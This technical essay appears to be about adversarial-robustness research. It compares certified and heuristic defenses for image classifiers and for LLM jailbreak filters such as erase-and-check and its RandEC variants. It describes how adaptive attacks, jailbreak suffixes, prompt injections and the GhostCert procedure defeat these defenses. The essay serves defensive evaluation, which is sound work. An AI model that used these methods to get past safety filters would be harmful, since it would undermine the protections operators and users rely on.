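A randomized ensemble contains several classifiers and picks one at random for each input. The attacker may know every classifier and its probability, but not which one the defense will pick. As Dbouk and Shanbhag recount in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Pinot and colleagues used game theory in 2020 to argue that a randomized classifier can always beat a deterministic one. They assumed that the attacker's strategy was deterministic, an assumption Meunier and colleagues removed in 2021.

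A theorem about the best possible randomized classifier doesn't guarantee that a training method will find it. Boosted adversarial training, the method Pinot and colleagues proposed, trains one network on attacked images in the usual way, then trains a second on images that fool the first. On CIFAR-10, with pixel changes of up to 8/255, an ensemble of two small networks withstood attacks on 61.1% of images, compared with 45.7% for the first network alone.

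The attack in that test was already adaptive. It followed the gradient of the average loss over both classifiers, which is the standard way to attack a randomized defense. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that, for linear classifiers, this method amounts to attacking a single blended classifier that may not exist in the ensemble.

Suppose a defense picks between two linear classifiers with equal probability. The first makes a mistake if the input moves more than 1 unit left, the second if it moves more than 1 unit down, and the attacker can move it 1.2 units. Moving it 1.2 units left causes the first classifier to make a mistake, so the defense fails half the time. But an attack that follows the averaged gradient moves the input diagonally, only 0.85 units left and 0.85 down, and neither classifier makes a mistake.

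A more thorough search doesn't help, because the diagonal move has the higher average loss (0.62 versus 0.56, using the standard logistic loss). Dbouk and Shanbhag saw the same effect in practice. When they gave the averaged attack ten random restarts, the ensemble's measured robustness rose slightly, from 61.1% to 63.0%.

The paper's own attack, ARC, goes through the ensemble's classifiers one at a time. It estimates the smallest step that would fool the current classifier, combines it with the change made to the image so far, and keeps the result unless the ensemble's average accuracy rises. The table gives the share of images on which each attack failed.

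| Network and data | Largest pixel change | First network alone | Ensemble, averaged gradient | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 51.88% | 63.86% | 48.65% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 4/255 | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ensembles looked at least 11 points better than a single network under the averaged attack, but they were three to five points worse under ARC. When Dbouk and Shanbhag varied how often the defense picks the first network, it did best against ARC when it picked that network every time. The game-theoretic argument still holds, since it concerns what randomization can achieve, but these ensembles didn't achieve it.

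### Random transformations of the input

BaRT, a defense from 2019, applies a random selection from 25 kinds of image transformation, each with random settings, before classifying the image. Randomized smoothing also makes random changes to the input, but its proof depends on Gaussian noise, for which Cohen and colleagues could calculate how far an attacker can shift the votes. BaRT has no such calculation. Sitawarin and colleagues broke it in 2022 with a complicated adaptive attack, according to *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues.

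Many simpler random defenses weren't random enough to stop even an ordinary attack. Gao and colleagues took five defenses that earlier researchers had broken by averaging the gradient over 10 to 1,000 random draws at each step. They turned the averaging off, adjusted the step size and number of steps, and still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against a defense that randomly rescales the image, 200 gradient calculations were as effective as 30,000. An attack that takes many small steps uses a new random draw at each step, so it averages over the randomness anyway. A designer who tests with only a few large steps could easily conclude that a defense is robust when the attack was just badly tuned.

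In defenses with more randomness, the strong random transformations also cause mistakes on ordinary images, so designers fine-tune the classifier on transformed images. Gao and colleagues did this with up to six of BaRT's transformations on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Accuracy on ordinary images recovered to more than 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

They also prove that this trade-off exists in a simple setting. Each input is a single number, drawn from a normal distribution around +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with standard deviation 1. The classifier goes by the sign, and the defense adds random noise with an average of 1. If the attacker can move an input by 0.5 and the noise also has standard deviation 1, the formulas of Gao and colleagues give these results:

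| Defense | Correct without an attack | Share of those still correct under attack | Correct under attack, of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Noise | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Noise, with the classifier adjusted for it | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many copies | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the noise seems to help only because that column leaves out the inputs the noisy classifier gets wrong even before the attack. The last column shows that the noisy classifier gets fewer inputs right under attack than the undefended one. Adjusting the classifier and taking a vote restores the accuracy and removes the apparent gain.

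Randomized smoothing would also end up with the undefended classifier in this example, but with a proof of how far each input can move before the answer changes.

### The argument over randomness

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument that random defenses are harder to attack because they are unpredictable. They built versions of three such defenses that reuse the same noise for every prediction. For randomized smoothing, the fixed version was as robust as the original once it used about five noisy copies of each input. A second defense, which nudges images toward what is typical under its model, behaved almost identically with and without fresh noise.

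The third was DiffPure, which removes noise with a diffusion model. It withstood the attack on 88% of images with fresh noise, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% when it always used the same one. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising. The 21 points gained from fresh noise could be real protection, or fresh noise may only have made the attack's search harder. The second seems more likely, since stronger attacks later brought DiffPure's robustness well below 67%.

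Chen and colleagues found a similar split between deterministic and randomized language-model defenses. They tested four deterministic defenses on three models, and robustness was 0% in eleven of the twelve combinations and 2% in the other. SmoothLLM and two other randomized defenses had robustness of up to 88%. The researchers consider this too high because a 20-token suffix should be long enough to change how a safety filter classifies the whole prompt.

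Randomness can still be useful. RandEC's 30% floor exists only because the attacker can't predict the sample, and randomized smoothing turns random votes into a certificate. In both cases, anyone can calculate how much protection the randomness provides. BaRT and the randomized ensembles had no such calculation, and the evidence for their robustness was that attacks against them had failed.

RandEC's randomness also need not hinder testing. Erasing suffixes of up to 20 tokens leaves only 20 remainders, so an attacker can run the filter on all of them and calculate the exact chance that RandEC will detect any candidate suffix.

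### Diffusion purification

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a defense called DiffPure, which adds enough noise to an image to drown out the attacker's change. A diffusion model, which is an image generator trained to remove noise, then removes the noise in many small steps, and the result goes to an ordinary classifier.

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about this process. The first is that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images more alike. The second is an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. This bound is the size of the attacker's change plus two terms that are never negative, so it can't guarantee that purification brings the image closer to the original. Neither theorem covers the classifier's answer, so DiffPure has no certificate for any image.

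Nie and colleagues tried to test DiffPure adaptively. Calculating the gradient through its many denoising steps takes more memory than a GPU has, so earlier researchers had used weaker attacks. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which gets the gradient by solving a second equation and needs little memory. DiffPure withstood AutoAttack on 70.64% of CIFAR-10 images with pixel changes of up to 8/255, a figure that *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also cites.

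The adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but numerical errors can make it inaccurate in practice. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced it with an approximation that removes the same amount of noise in few enough steps to calculate the gradient directly. Under projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard attack that takes repeated gradient steps within the allowed limit, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint gradient and 46.84% with the new one. They tested only 512 images, but a drop of 27.5 points is far too large to be due to chance.

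Lee and Kim found a larger drop in GDMP, a related defense, whose accuracy under attack fell from 75.59% to 24.06%. They also found that adding purification to an already robust classifier reduced its accuracy under attack from 69.03% to 58.24%.

Around the time DiffPure appeared, *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr et al., 2022) put the same kind of denoiser inside a certified defense. The defense adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes it in a single step and classifies the result. It repeats this 100,000 times for each CIFAR-10 image and counts the votes. This is ordinary randomized smoothing, with the denoiser and classifier together as f, so a poor denoiser would make the certified radius smaller, but the certificate would still be sound.

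The table compares results on CIFAR-10 under matching threat models. The DiffPure figures come from Lee and Kim's tests with the smaller of their two classifiers.

| Largest change allowed | DiffPure under AutoAttack | DiffPure under PGD | Certified accuracy with a diffusion denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 in each pixel value | 63.60% | 46.84% | none reported |
| Euclidean distance of 0.5 | 81.70% | 79.45% | 63.0%, or 65.5% with fine-tuning |

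The stronger attack made a large difference in the first row and very little in the second, so results in one threat model don't reliably predict results in the other. In the second row, the certified figure is about 14 points below the tested one. The two figures are not lower and upper bounds for the same system, because Carlini and colleagues used a different classifier and the full test set.

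The certificate also does not cover the changes in the first row. Changing all 3,072 pixel values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 1.74. Carlini and colleagues report certified accuracy only up to a distance of 1, where it is at most 35.5%. A certified radius of 0.5 covers every attack that changes each pixel value by up to about 2.3/255.

The certificate is also slow to compute. At the 825 images per second that Carlini and colleagues report, processing 100,000 noisy copies takes about two minutes. The noise also reduces accuracy on ordinary images from 97.9% to 88.1%, or to 91.2% with fine-tuning. Later work has improved the denoising, but *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) still describes the method as limited to small attacks.

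Attacks outside these threat models can do much more damage. DiffBreak makes smooth changes across large areas of the image, which denoisers tend to leave in place. *TARO* (2026) reports that the attack reduced robust accuracy to 0.0% for both a DiffPure variant and a single denoising step. The certificate by Carlini and colleagues still holds because it covers only changes within a fixed distance and applies to a vote over many copies.

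### Defenses without a provable relative

Most broken defenses had no related proof of robustness. By 2020, nearly all new image defenses came with adaptive tests, compared with almost none in 2017 and about a third in 2018. These tests guaranteed little, as Tramèr and colleagues showed that year by breaking thirteen defenses. Many designers had tested their defense with an attack that broke an earlier one, without adapting the attack. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried, and most of the defenses added no robustness. Tramèr and colleagues don't claim that the underlying ideas are worthless, only that showing their worth would take a stronger test.

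Five years later, language-model defenses had the same problem. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested adaptive attacks on twelve defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden content, and others to stop prompt injections, in which text from someone else, such as an email, makes the model act against its user. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

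One of these defenses repeats the user's request after any untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of the request. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against this defense as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that adapted its attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

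The results for filters are the most relevant to erase-and-check. Nasr and colleagues attacked four filters, at least three of which belong to the same family of networks as DistilBERT. Their search had access to each filter's confidence score and succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the filters and 71% of the time against the fourth. The filter inside RandEC is probably just as weak on its own. Full erase-and-check still works with a filter this weak, but the variants lose part of the protection.

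Neither study includes a sampled or greedy version of an exhaustive check, so both provide only indirect evidence about heuristic variants of certified defenses. The attack success rates also aren't a fair estimate of how often such variants would fail, because researchers choose which defenses to attack, and a broken defense makes a better paper. But the results do show that surviving attacks designed for other defenses is very weak evidence of how a defense will do against an attack designed for it.

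### How much the attack's target matters

Chen and colleagues measured the effect of adaptation directly. They protected Llama 3 with a perplexity filter and attacked it with suffixes for 50 harmful requests. Their attack treats the model and filter as a single system and looks for suffixes that get through both. They then removed one feature at a time, kept the same limit of 100 search steps, and ran each version three times:

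| Version of the attack | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Full attack | 88.0% |
| Uses gradients to choose tokens | 42.7% |
| Starts from the same suffix for every request | 36.0% |
| Ignores differences in how the suffix splits into tokens | 9.3% |
| Targets the model without the filter | 8.0% |

With up to 500 steps, the full attack succeeded 99.3% of the time. A designer who tested only the last version in the table would have reported that the defense stops 92% of attacks. Overlooking a mere implementation detail, how the text splits into tokens, would have been almost as misleading.

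Success rates varied widely between runs. The attack on the bare model succeeded 2%, 0% and 22% of the time, and the version with gradients ranged from 4% to 82%. A single run of a weak attack is therefore not a reliable measure of its success rate. Still, the worst run of the full attack succeeded 86% of the time, far more often than the best run against the bare model.

Kumar and colleagues' test of RandEC resembles the last row, since GCG targeted only the filter and didn't account for the erasing. That doesn't mean RandEC's true detection rate is close to zero. A perplexity filter is designed to catch the gibberish that an attack on the bare model produces, whereas RandEC runs the same filter that GCG had already fooled, but on shorter texts. RandEC also has its 30% floor, so if the filter flags every clean request, an attack's worst-case success rate on a single attempt is between just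 under 10%, the measured rate, and 70%.

GreedyEC and GradEC have no such limit against suffixes of two or more tokens, so an adaptive attack could in principle succeed every time.

### Cost and knowledge

Some adaptive attacks take very little effort or computation, although designers sometimes object that such attacks take too much to be realistic. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, describes an image defense from a leading security conference whose accuracy under attack fell to 0% after he changed one line of its evaluation code. The designers repaired the defense twice, and Carlini broke each repair by changing one more line.

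The original results were also impossible. The designers claimed more than 60% accuracy on handwritten digits against an attacker who could change every pixel by up to half its range. Such an attacker can turn every digit into the same plain gray square, so no classifier can do better than 10%.

An adaptive attack on RandEC should also be practical. With 100 steps and 512 candidate suffixes per step, as in Chen and colleagues' comparison, an attacker would test 51,200 candidates. Running DistilBERT on all 21 versions of each candidate would take about 1.1 million checks, or roughly an hour on one GPU at the speed Kumar and colleagues measured. Finding a suffix that survives erasure might take a longer search, but the test would still need little compute compared with training and evaluating most defenses.

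Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense works at all, not how long it takes to break. They accept that computation can be a barrier to attack, as it is in cryptography, but a defense that a cluster of GPUs can break in a day doesn't have that kind of security.

Nasr and colleagues tested the other objection, that real attackers don't know how the defense works, by attacking MELON. This defense runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model tries to take the same actions. The attack succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it, so secrecy helped but still left the defense failing in most cases.

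This objection is especially weak for RandEC because Kumar and colleagues already gave the attacker the filter's weights in their test, and those are much harder to obtain than the knowledge that the defense erases tokens.

Some broken defenses may still stop weaker attackers. Gao and colleagues found that random transformations can hinder an attacker who gets only a few queries, and Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks. A designer can rely on such limits on the attacker if the threat model includes them.

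### What a failed adaptive attack leaves open

A failed adaptive attack is better evidence of robustness than a failed ordinary attack, but it still gives only an upper bound. Nie and colleagues' own adaptive test put DiffPure's robust accuracy at 71.29% for the larger of two classifiers. Lee and Kim reduced this to 51.13%, and *ADBM* (2024) then reduced it to 45.83%. Each figure came from a serious attack on the complete defense, and the second could not have been predicted from the first.

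Current defenses that have survived adaptive attacks could still fail against different ones. For example, Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, broke one language-model defense and proposed another that held their best adaptive attack to a 7% success rate, but a different attacker might succeed more often.

A failed attack can prove that no allowed change to an input would succeed, if the attack is proven to find such a change whenever one exists. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved this for the ARC attack on ensembles of binary linear classifiers. If every classifier labels the original input correctly and some allowed change fools at least one of them, ARC will find such a change. For neural networks, ARC relies on a linear approximation, so the guarantee no longer holds.

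No attack on RandEC has a guarantee like that. If a well-designed adaptive attack failed to push its detection rate below 80%, for example, users would have good reason to expect better than 30%, but 30% would still be the proved minimum.

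## When giving up the certificate can be reasonable

RandEC's proved minimum of 30%, and the lack of any minimum for GreedyEC and GradEC against longer suffixes, don't by themselves make the variants a bad choice. Designers who prefer them have a serious argument, which rests on four premises. Certificates cover such narrow threat models that losing one matters little. Certified procedures need too much computation to deploy, so their proofs don't protect any system in use. Many real attackers only reuse published attacks. A variant keeps much of the strength of the certified defense it approximates because it works in the same way.

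### Certificates for the wrong answer

A 2025 position paper by Cullen, Montague and colleagues supports the first premise. They argue that certified robustness does not yet amount to security, partly because users may think a guarantee covers more than it does. A certificate also can't show whether an input is clean. A system that certifies inputs as they arrive calculates the safe radius around each one, even if an attacker has already altered it.

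Vo, Haq and colleagues (2025), in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, built an attack on this weakness. GhostCert alters an image so that a smoothed classifier gives it both the wrong class and a large certified radius:

1. Divide the image into regions and choose the five that most influence the classifier.
2. Make many noisy copies and find a change to those regions that increases the average error over all the copies.
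3. Scale the change to the allowed size and repeat.

An ordinary attack needs only one wrong answer, but GhostCert needs the wrong class to win the vote among noisy copies by a large majority, because the margin determines the certified radius.

In one example, the original image had a certified radius of 0.40. After a change of size 4, it received the wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23. Vo and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies per certificate, and 1.23 is the largest radius possible with that many at σ = 0.5. If the example used that noise level, the classifier assigned practically every copy to the wrong class.

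As Vo and colleagues stress, the attack does not invalidate any certificate. The original certificate covers changes up to 0.40, and the attacker's change was ten times as large. The new certificate is also true, because the smoothed classifier gives the same wrong answer everywhere within 1.23 of the altered image. The regions covered by two certificates for different classes can't overlap, so an attacker who wants a radius of 1.23 for the wrong class must move this image by at least 0.40 + 1.23 = 1.63.

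A change of size 4 can be hard to see. If it were spread evenly over an ImageNet image, it would alter each color value by less than three levels out of 255, but GhostCert concentrates it in a few regions. In a survey, people found GhostCert's images more natural than those of an earlier attack in 58% to 74% of comparisons. The survey didn't measure how often people notice the change.

Vo and colleagues tested each classifier and noise level on 100 ImageNet images that the classifier had labeled correctly. Against a group of three networks smoothed with σ = 0.25, GhostCert obtained a certificate for a class the attacker chose on more than 80% of images, compared with just over 20% for the earlier attack. More noise made this harder. In a smaller test with 20 images and σ = 0.5, GhostCert never succeeded with changes of size 2 and succeeded 30% of the time with changes of size 10. They also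 report success rates near 100% for attacks that didn't target a particular class, but that measure counts every image that loses its original certificate, including those on which the classifier abstains.

A defender could reject every image without a certified radius of at least 4, but almost none would pass. Cohen and colleagues could certify only 12% of ImageNet images even at radius 3.

Certificates can help an attacker. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses each certificate to rule out a region, then steps beyond it. Once the attack finds a wrong answer, the certificate for the wrong class shows how far it can move back toward the original image without losing that answer. The median change to the image was more than 10% smaller than with comparable attacks. Cullen, Liu and colleagues advise keeping certificates confidential, but an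 attacker who has the model can calculate them.

These results make certified defenses less valuable than they may appear, but they don't make heuristic variants any stronger. A smoothed classifier without a certificate is just as vulnerable to a change of size 4 as one with a certificate.

### Good inputs that a certified system rejects

A certified system can also fail by rejecting inputs that it would have classified correctly. *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker can cause this with input changes that the threat model allows.

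Suppose a system accepts an image only if the model gives the same answer everywhere within a distance of 1. It accepts an image if the nearest one with a different answer is 1.5 away. An attacker then moves the image 0.8 toward that boundary. The model's answer is still correct, but the boundary is now only 0.7 away, so the system rejects the image. To be safe from this attack, an image must be 2 away from the boundary, twice the distance the system checks. Leino and colleagues find that every defense of this type has this problem, even if its certification procedure is complete.

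Cohen and colleagues report certified accuracy on ImageNet of 49% at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. These figures suggest that an attacker limited to changes of 0.5 could threaten up to about a quarter of the images that a system requiring a certified radius of 0.5 normally accepts. The estimate is rough because the two figures come from different noise levels.

Larger changes can do more damage. GhostCert's changes of size 2 made a smoothed network abstain on 84% of images at σ = 0.5, but only 8% at σ = 0.25 or σ = 1. A change of size 2 is larger than any radius the test could certify at σ = 0.5, so the 84% doesn't measure the attack that Leino and colleagues describe.

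How much this matters depends on what happens to rejected inputs. They may go to a human reviewer or a slower system, which an attacker could overload. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) shows how to prepare such an attack during training. With 1% of the training data poisoned, later adding a trigger to inputs reduced the share that the system could certify by up to 95 percentage points.

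Heuristic defenses that reject suspicious inputs can be just as overcautious as certified ones, so giving up the certificate doesn't solve that problem. CCAT, for example, rejected only 1.82% of unaltered handwritten digits. But *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) reports that for 99.30% of the digits, CCAT rejects some version in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 0.02, or about five brightness levels out of 255.

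For a chatbot's safety filter, the attacker is usually the user, who gains nothing by having a harmless prompt rejected. Degradation attacks, which cause harmless inputs to be rejected, are a greater concern when someone else can alter the input, as with road signs or incoming email.

### What a narrow guarantee still adds

Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, defend narrow certificates. They prove that if an attacker can't change an input by more than the certified radius, any input that passes the check gets the same answer as the original. This theorem and the claim that certificates can't distinguish clean inputs from altered ones are both true, because the theorem doesn't cover GhostCert, whose changes are larger than the radius.

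Within that limit, the theorem covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, which no test result for RandEC, GreedyEC or GradEC does. Mangal and colleagues also argue that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement for use in critical systems. An attacker who can make large changes can also make small ones, so a model that fails against small changes also fails when large changes are allowed.

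Some narrow guarantees fit the actual threat well. Spammers try to make spam look legitimate and have no reason to do the reverse, so AIhub's *asymmetric certified robustness via feature convex neural networks* (2023) proposes certifying only the class that attackers want to avoid. It lists malware and phishing detection as similar cases. Erase-and-check likewise certifies only harmful prompts.

Losing such a guarantee matters less when other attacks already work. If rephrased requests succeed nine times in ten, protection against suffixes adds little. But in the JailbreakBench tests of full erase-and-check, no attack worked on more than a quarter of requests. A suffix designed for RandEC might get past the filter up to 70% of the time, even if the filter flags every harmful request that has no suffix. The chatbot would still have to comply, but suffixes could become the easiest attack. This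 reason for giving up the certificate is therefore weak for a system that already resists other attacks fairly well.

### Comparing the cost with the stakes

The second premise is correct about many certified defenses. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners have not widely adopted these defenses. They report that leading methods for certifying an existing network can take up to five minutes per input, even when the network is small. They also consider sampling methods such as randomized smoothing to require too much computation to certify inputs as they arrive. They prefer networks with a built-in Lipschitz bound, which standard transformers lack.

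A designer may only need to certify a test set once, before deployment, rather than every input. This gives a lower bound on average accuracy under attack if later inputs resemble the test set. Certification at 110 seconds per image is far too slow for a live service, but certifying 500 test images takes about 15 hours, which is reasonable for an evaluation.

A one-time evaluation doesn't reduce the computation erase-and-check needs, because the defense itself has to run on every prompt. An operator who certifies the full procedure but deploys RandEC doesn't keep the same guarantee.

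Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour, and one prompt in a million is an attack that full erase-and-check would stop but the variant would miss. The full procedure is then worth its cost if one missed attack would do more damage than the dollar amount in the last column. These amounts are rough and use the earlier time estimates for DistilBERT.

| Threat model | Time saved per prompt | Cost per million prompts |
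|---|---|---|
| 20-token suffix | 0.04 seconds | $22 |
| One inserted block, 100-token prompt | 8 seconds at most | $4,400 |
| Six scattered tokens, 100-token prompt | about six weeks | $2 billion |

For suffixes, almost any harm worth filtering for would justify spending $22. For scattered tokens, hardly any company could pay the cost, so a variant may be the only practical defense. The choice is less clear for insertion, because $4,400 is small compared with the cost of a serious failure, but users may not wait eight seconds for an answer.

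Wrongly rejecting fewer safe prompts is a better argument for using RandEC against suffixes than its speed. With DistilBERT, full erase-and-check wrongly rejects about 2% of safe prompts, or 20,000 per million if users' prompts resemble the test set. RandEC can lower this number but not raise it, and for a busy service, the reduction may be worth far more than $22.

### Casual and determined attackers

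The third premise is plausible for casual misuse. Someone who copies a jailbreak from a forum probably won't design a new attack when it fails. In the August 2026 audit of public jailbreak prompts, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts without any defense, which suggests that copied attacks can be weak. But if the model already refuses these prompts, the variant adds little protection against them.

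Suppose 1,000 people each try once to get past RandEC. Of these, 990 copy existing GCG suffixes, which RandEC detects 90% of the time, and ten use suffixes designed to survive erasure, which it detects 30% of the time. RandEC stops 894 of the 1,000 people. An operator who sees this figure could reasonably conclude that the defense works.

Suppose one of the ten publishes a method for making such suffixes and everyone uses it. RandEC then stops only 300 people on the first attempt. If each person may try three times and RandEC draws a new sample each time, only 27 fail all three times. The original test result therefore no longer applies once a single determined attacker gives casual users a better attack.

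The operator can respond by adding the new suffixes to the filter's training data or by switching to full erase-and-check. Fixing the filter after it fails may be good enough if it mainly prevents offensive jokes, because the operator can tolerate some failures in the meantime. But if one answer could help someone build a weapon, a later fix is too late, since the user already has the answer.

### Shared design without a shared proof

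The fourth premise is mistaken because a variant can follow much of the certified procedure without meeting the condition its proof depends on. The variants erase tokens and run the same filter, but they don't always check the original request, which the certificate requires.

Even a combination of certified models may lack a certificate. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that combining several certifiable models can reduce robustness. Suppose a system tries model A first and uses model B only if it can't certify A's answer. For a photograph of a cat, it can't certify A's answer, so it returns B's certified answer, "cat". An attacker then makes a small change that B's certificate covers. The system can now certify A's answer, "dog", so it returns that without running B. The system's answer has changed even though both certificates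 are correct.

Maleki and Adibi's two-stage verifier has a similar design, but it avoids this problem and preserves the guarantee because both stages check the same network.

The proof of a method also doesn't cover mistakes in its code. Tobler et al. (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found an error in a published certifier for networks with a Lipschitz bound. If a network gives every class the same score, the margin is zero and so is the safe radius, but the certifier approved such outputs for changes of any size. An attacker with the network's weights could search for an input that produces equal scores, and Tobler et al. confirmed that this worked on models for three image datasets. This error and the rounding errors that Jin and colleagues exploited are reasons to check implementations of certified defenses carefully, but they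 don't support the idea that a different algorithm inherits the proof.

A variant may still give some protection in practice, since erasing tokens disables many existing adversarial suffixes, but the designer has to test each variant separately.

### Where the exchange is defensible

A heuristic variant is easiest to justify when the full procedure takes too much compute for the attacks that matter. With a filter like DistilBERT, the full procedure is impractical for adversarial tokens scattered through long prompts, but practical for 20-token suffixes. An operator worried about both could run all 21 suffix checks to keep the suffix certificate, and add a sampled or greedy search for scattered tokens.

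The operator should also be able to tolerate a successful attack. A variant makes more sense as one layer of protection than as the only barrier to serious harm. The other layers might include the chatbot's own refusals, a check on its answers and a limit on repeated attempts. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss 1% only if their failures are independent. An attacker can look for an input that defeats both, as Chen and colleagues did with a perplexity filter and the model behind it. Someone therefore needs to test the complete system by attacking it, and to repeat the test when the filter changes or a better attack appears.

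Finally, the people who rely on the variant need to know its limits. The position paper warns that users may read too much into a genuine certificate, and they are even more likely to read too much into a variant that has almost the same name as a certified defense. An operator who sees RandEC's 90% detection rate should also see its proved minimum and the attack used in the test.

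## Weaker guarantees that can still be stated, and how to report them

Several guarantees are weaker than a full certificate but stronger than a test result, and RandEC's 30% minimum is one of them. They differ mainly in which of the attacker's choices they cover. Readers can compare them only if the designer states what holds for every attack and what holds only on average.

### Five kinds of claim

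The table lists the main kinds of claim, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Kind of claim | What it promises | Example | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic, for each input | For every certified input, no change within the threat model alters the answer | Erase-and-check with DistilBERT | Make a change outside the threat model, or use a request that the filter misses |
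| High-probability, for each input | The same, but each certificate has a small, known chance of being false | Randomized smoothing, with a 0.1% chance | Make a change outside the threat model, or push the vote so close to a tie that the system abstains |
| Conditional | A guarantee that holds if an assumption about the attack or the model is true | SmoothLLM, if changing k characters disables the attack string | Find an attack that breaks the assumption |
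| Marginal | The average failure rate stays below a limit for inputs drawn from a given distribution | ProxC, described below | Pick inputs on which the defense fails |
| Empirical only | The attacks tried so far failed on a stated share of the test inputs | GreedyEC's 94% | Design a new attack |

The ranking of conditional and marginal guarantees is debatable. A conditional guarantee may be nearly as good as a deterministic one if the defender can check its assumption, but it may be less useful than a marginal one if the attacker controls whether the assumption holds, as with SmoothLLM. Marginal guarantees also depend on an assumption about where the inputs come from.

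A stated probability means little unless the designer also says what is random. In the randomized smoothing of Cohen and colleagues, the defender may by chance compute a false certificate, but a true certificate covers every attack within its radius, however often the attacker tries. RandEC's guarantee also applies to each input, but a random draw decides the outcome of each submission, so an attacker who fails can try again.

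### A cheap stand-in for an expensive certificate

ProxC, short for "proxy certificate", shows how much computation a marginal guarantee can save. Zargarbashi and colleagues designed it to replace most of the computation in randomized smoothing. The system still chooses a label by majority vote over 50 noisy copies of the image. It then makes one more noisy copy, instead of the 1,950 otherwise used to certify that label, and checks the model's score for the chosen class. If the score is above a threshold, the system accepts the label, and otherwise it abstains.

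A false approval occurs when an attacker has changed the label and the proxy approves the altered image anyway. Let flipped(x′) be 1 if the altered image x′ gets a different label from the clean image x, and 0 otherwise. For each clean image, take the change within the threat model that maximizes

flipped(x′) × (chance that the proxy approves x′).

ProxC guarantees that the average of these maximums over clean images is at most α, which is 5% in most of the experiments. The guarantee holds even if the attacker makes the worst possible change to every image, but it limits only the average.

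The designer sets the threshold by conformal risk control, a statistical method that uses a sample of typical inputs to keep an average error rate below a chosen limit:

1. Collect n typical images that the model has not trained on. They need no labels.
2. Run the full randomized smoothing certificate on each image and note which ones it fails to certify.
3. Add noise to each image once and record the model's score for the chosen class.
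4. Count the uncertified images with scores above a proposed threshold, add one, and divide by n + 1.
5. Use the lowest threshold for which the result stays within a limit stricter than α.

Only uncertified images count, because smoothing already guarantees that no allowed change can flip the labels of the others. Some uncertified images are in fact robust, so the threshold is more conservative than necessary.

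The stricter limit allows for the attacker's influence on the proxy. A change of size r can raise the chance of approval from p to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ), by the same worst-case calculation that gives the smoothing certificate its radius. Working backward from α gives the limit for clean images:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ).

With α = 5%, r = 0.14 and σ = 0.5, this is 2.7%. A designer with 500 calibration images would lower the threshold until 12 uncertified images were approved, since 13/501 is 2.6% and 14/501 is 2.8%.

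Extending the bound from single images to the average also needs a proof, because some images are easier to attack than others. Zargarbashi and colleagues show that the attacker gains most when every image starts with the same chance of approval. So if the average chance is 2.7%, an attack can't raise it above 5%, however unevenly the chances are spread. The smoothing certificates used for calibration can be false up to 0.1% of the time, so the exact bound is 5.1%.

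### What exchangeability means

The guarantee assumes that the calibration images and the new clean image are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change the probability of any result. Suppose we shuffle 501 photographs, calibrate on the first 500 and give the last one to the proxy. Each photograph was equally likely to come last, so the error rate among the 500 is a fair guide to the chance of an error on the last. Adding one to the count treats the unseen photograph as an error, which makes the estimate conservative.

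This assumption can fail even without an attacker. Summer photographs may not represent winter ones, and a model is often unusually confident about images from its training data. If the inputs change, the designer can recalibrate by running the compute-intensive certificate on some recent inputs.

Only the clean image has to be exchangeable with the calibration images. The attacker may then alter it in any way the threat model allows.

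### What ProxC saves on ImageNet

The table shows results on ImageNet for changes of up to 0.14 in Euclidean distance. The first three rows use the same network. LipNeXt-2B is a much larger network with a built-in Lipschitz bound.

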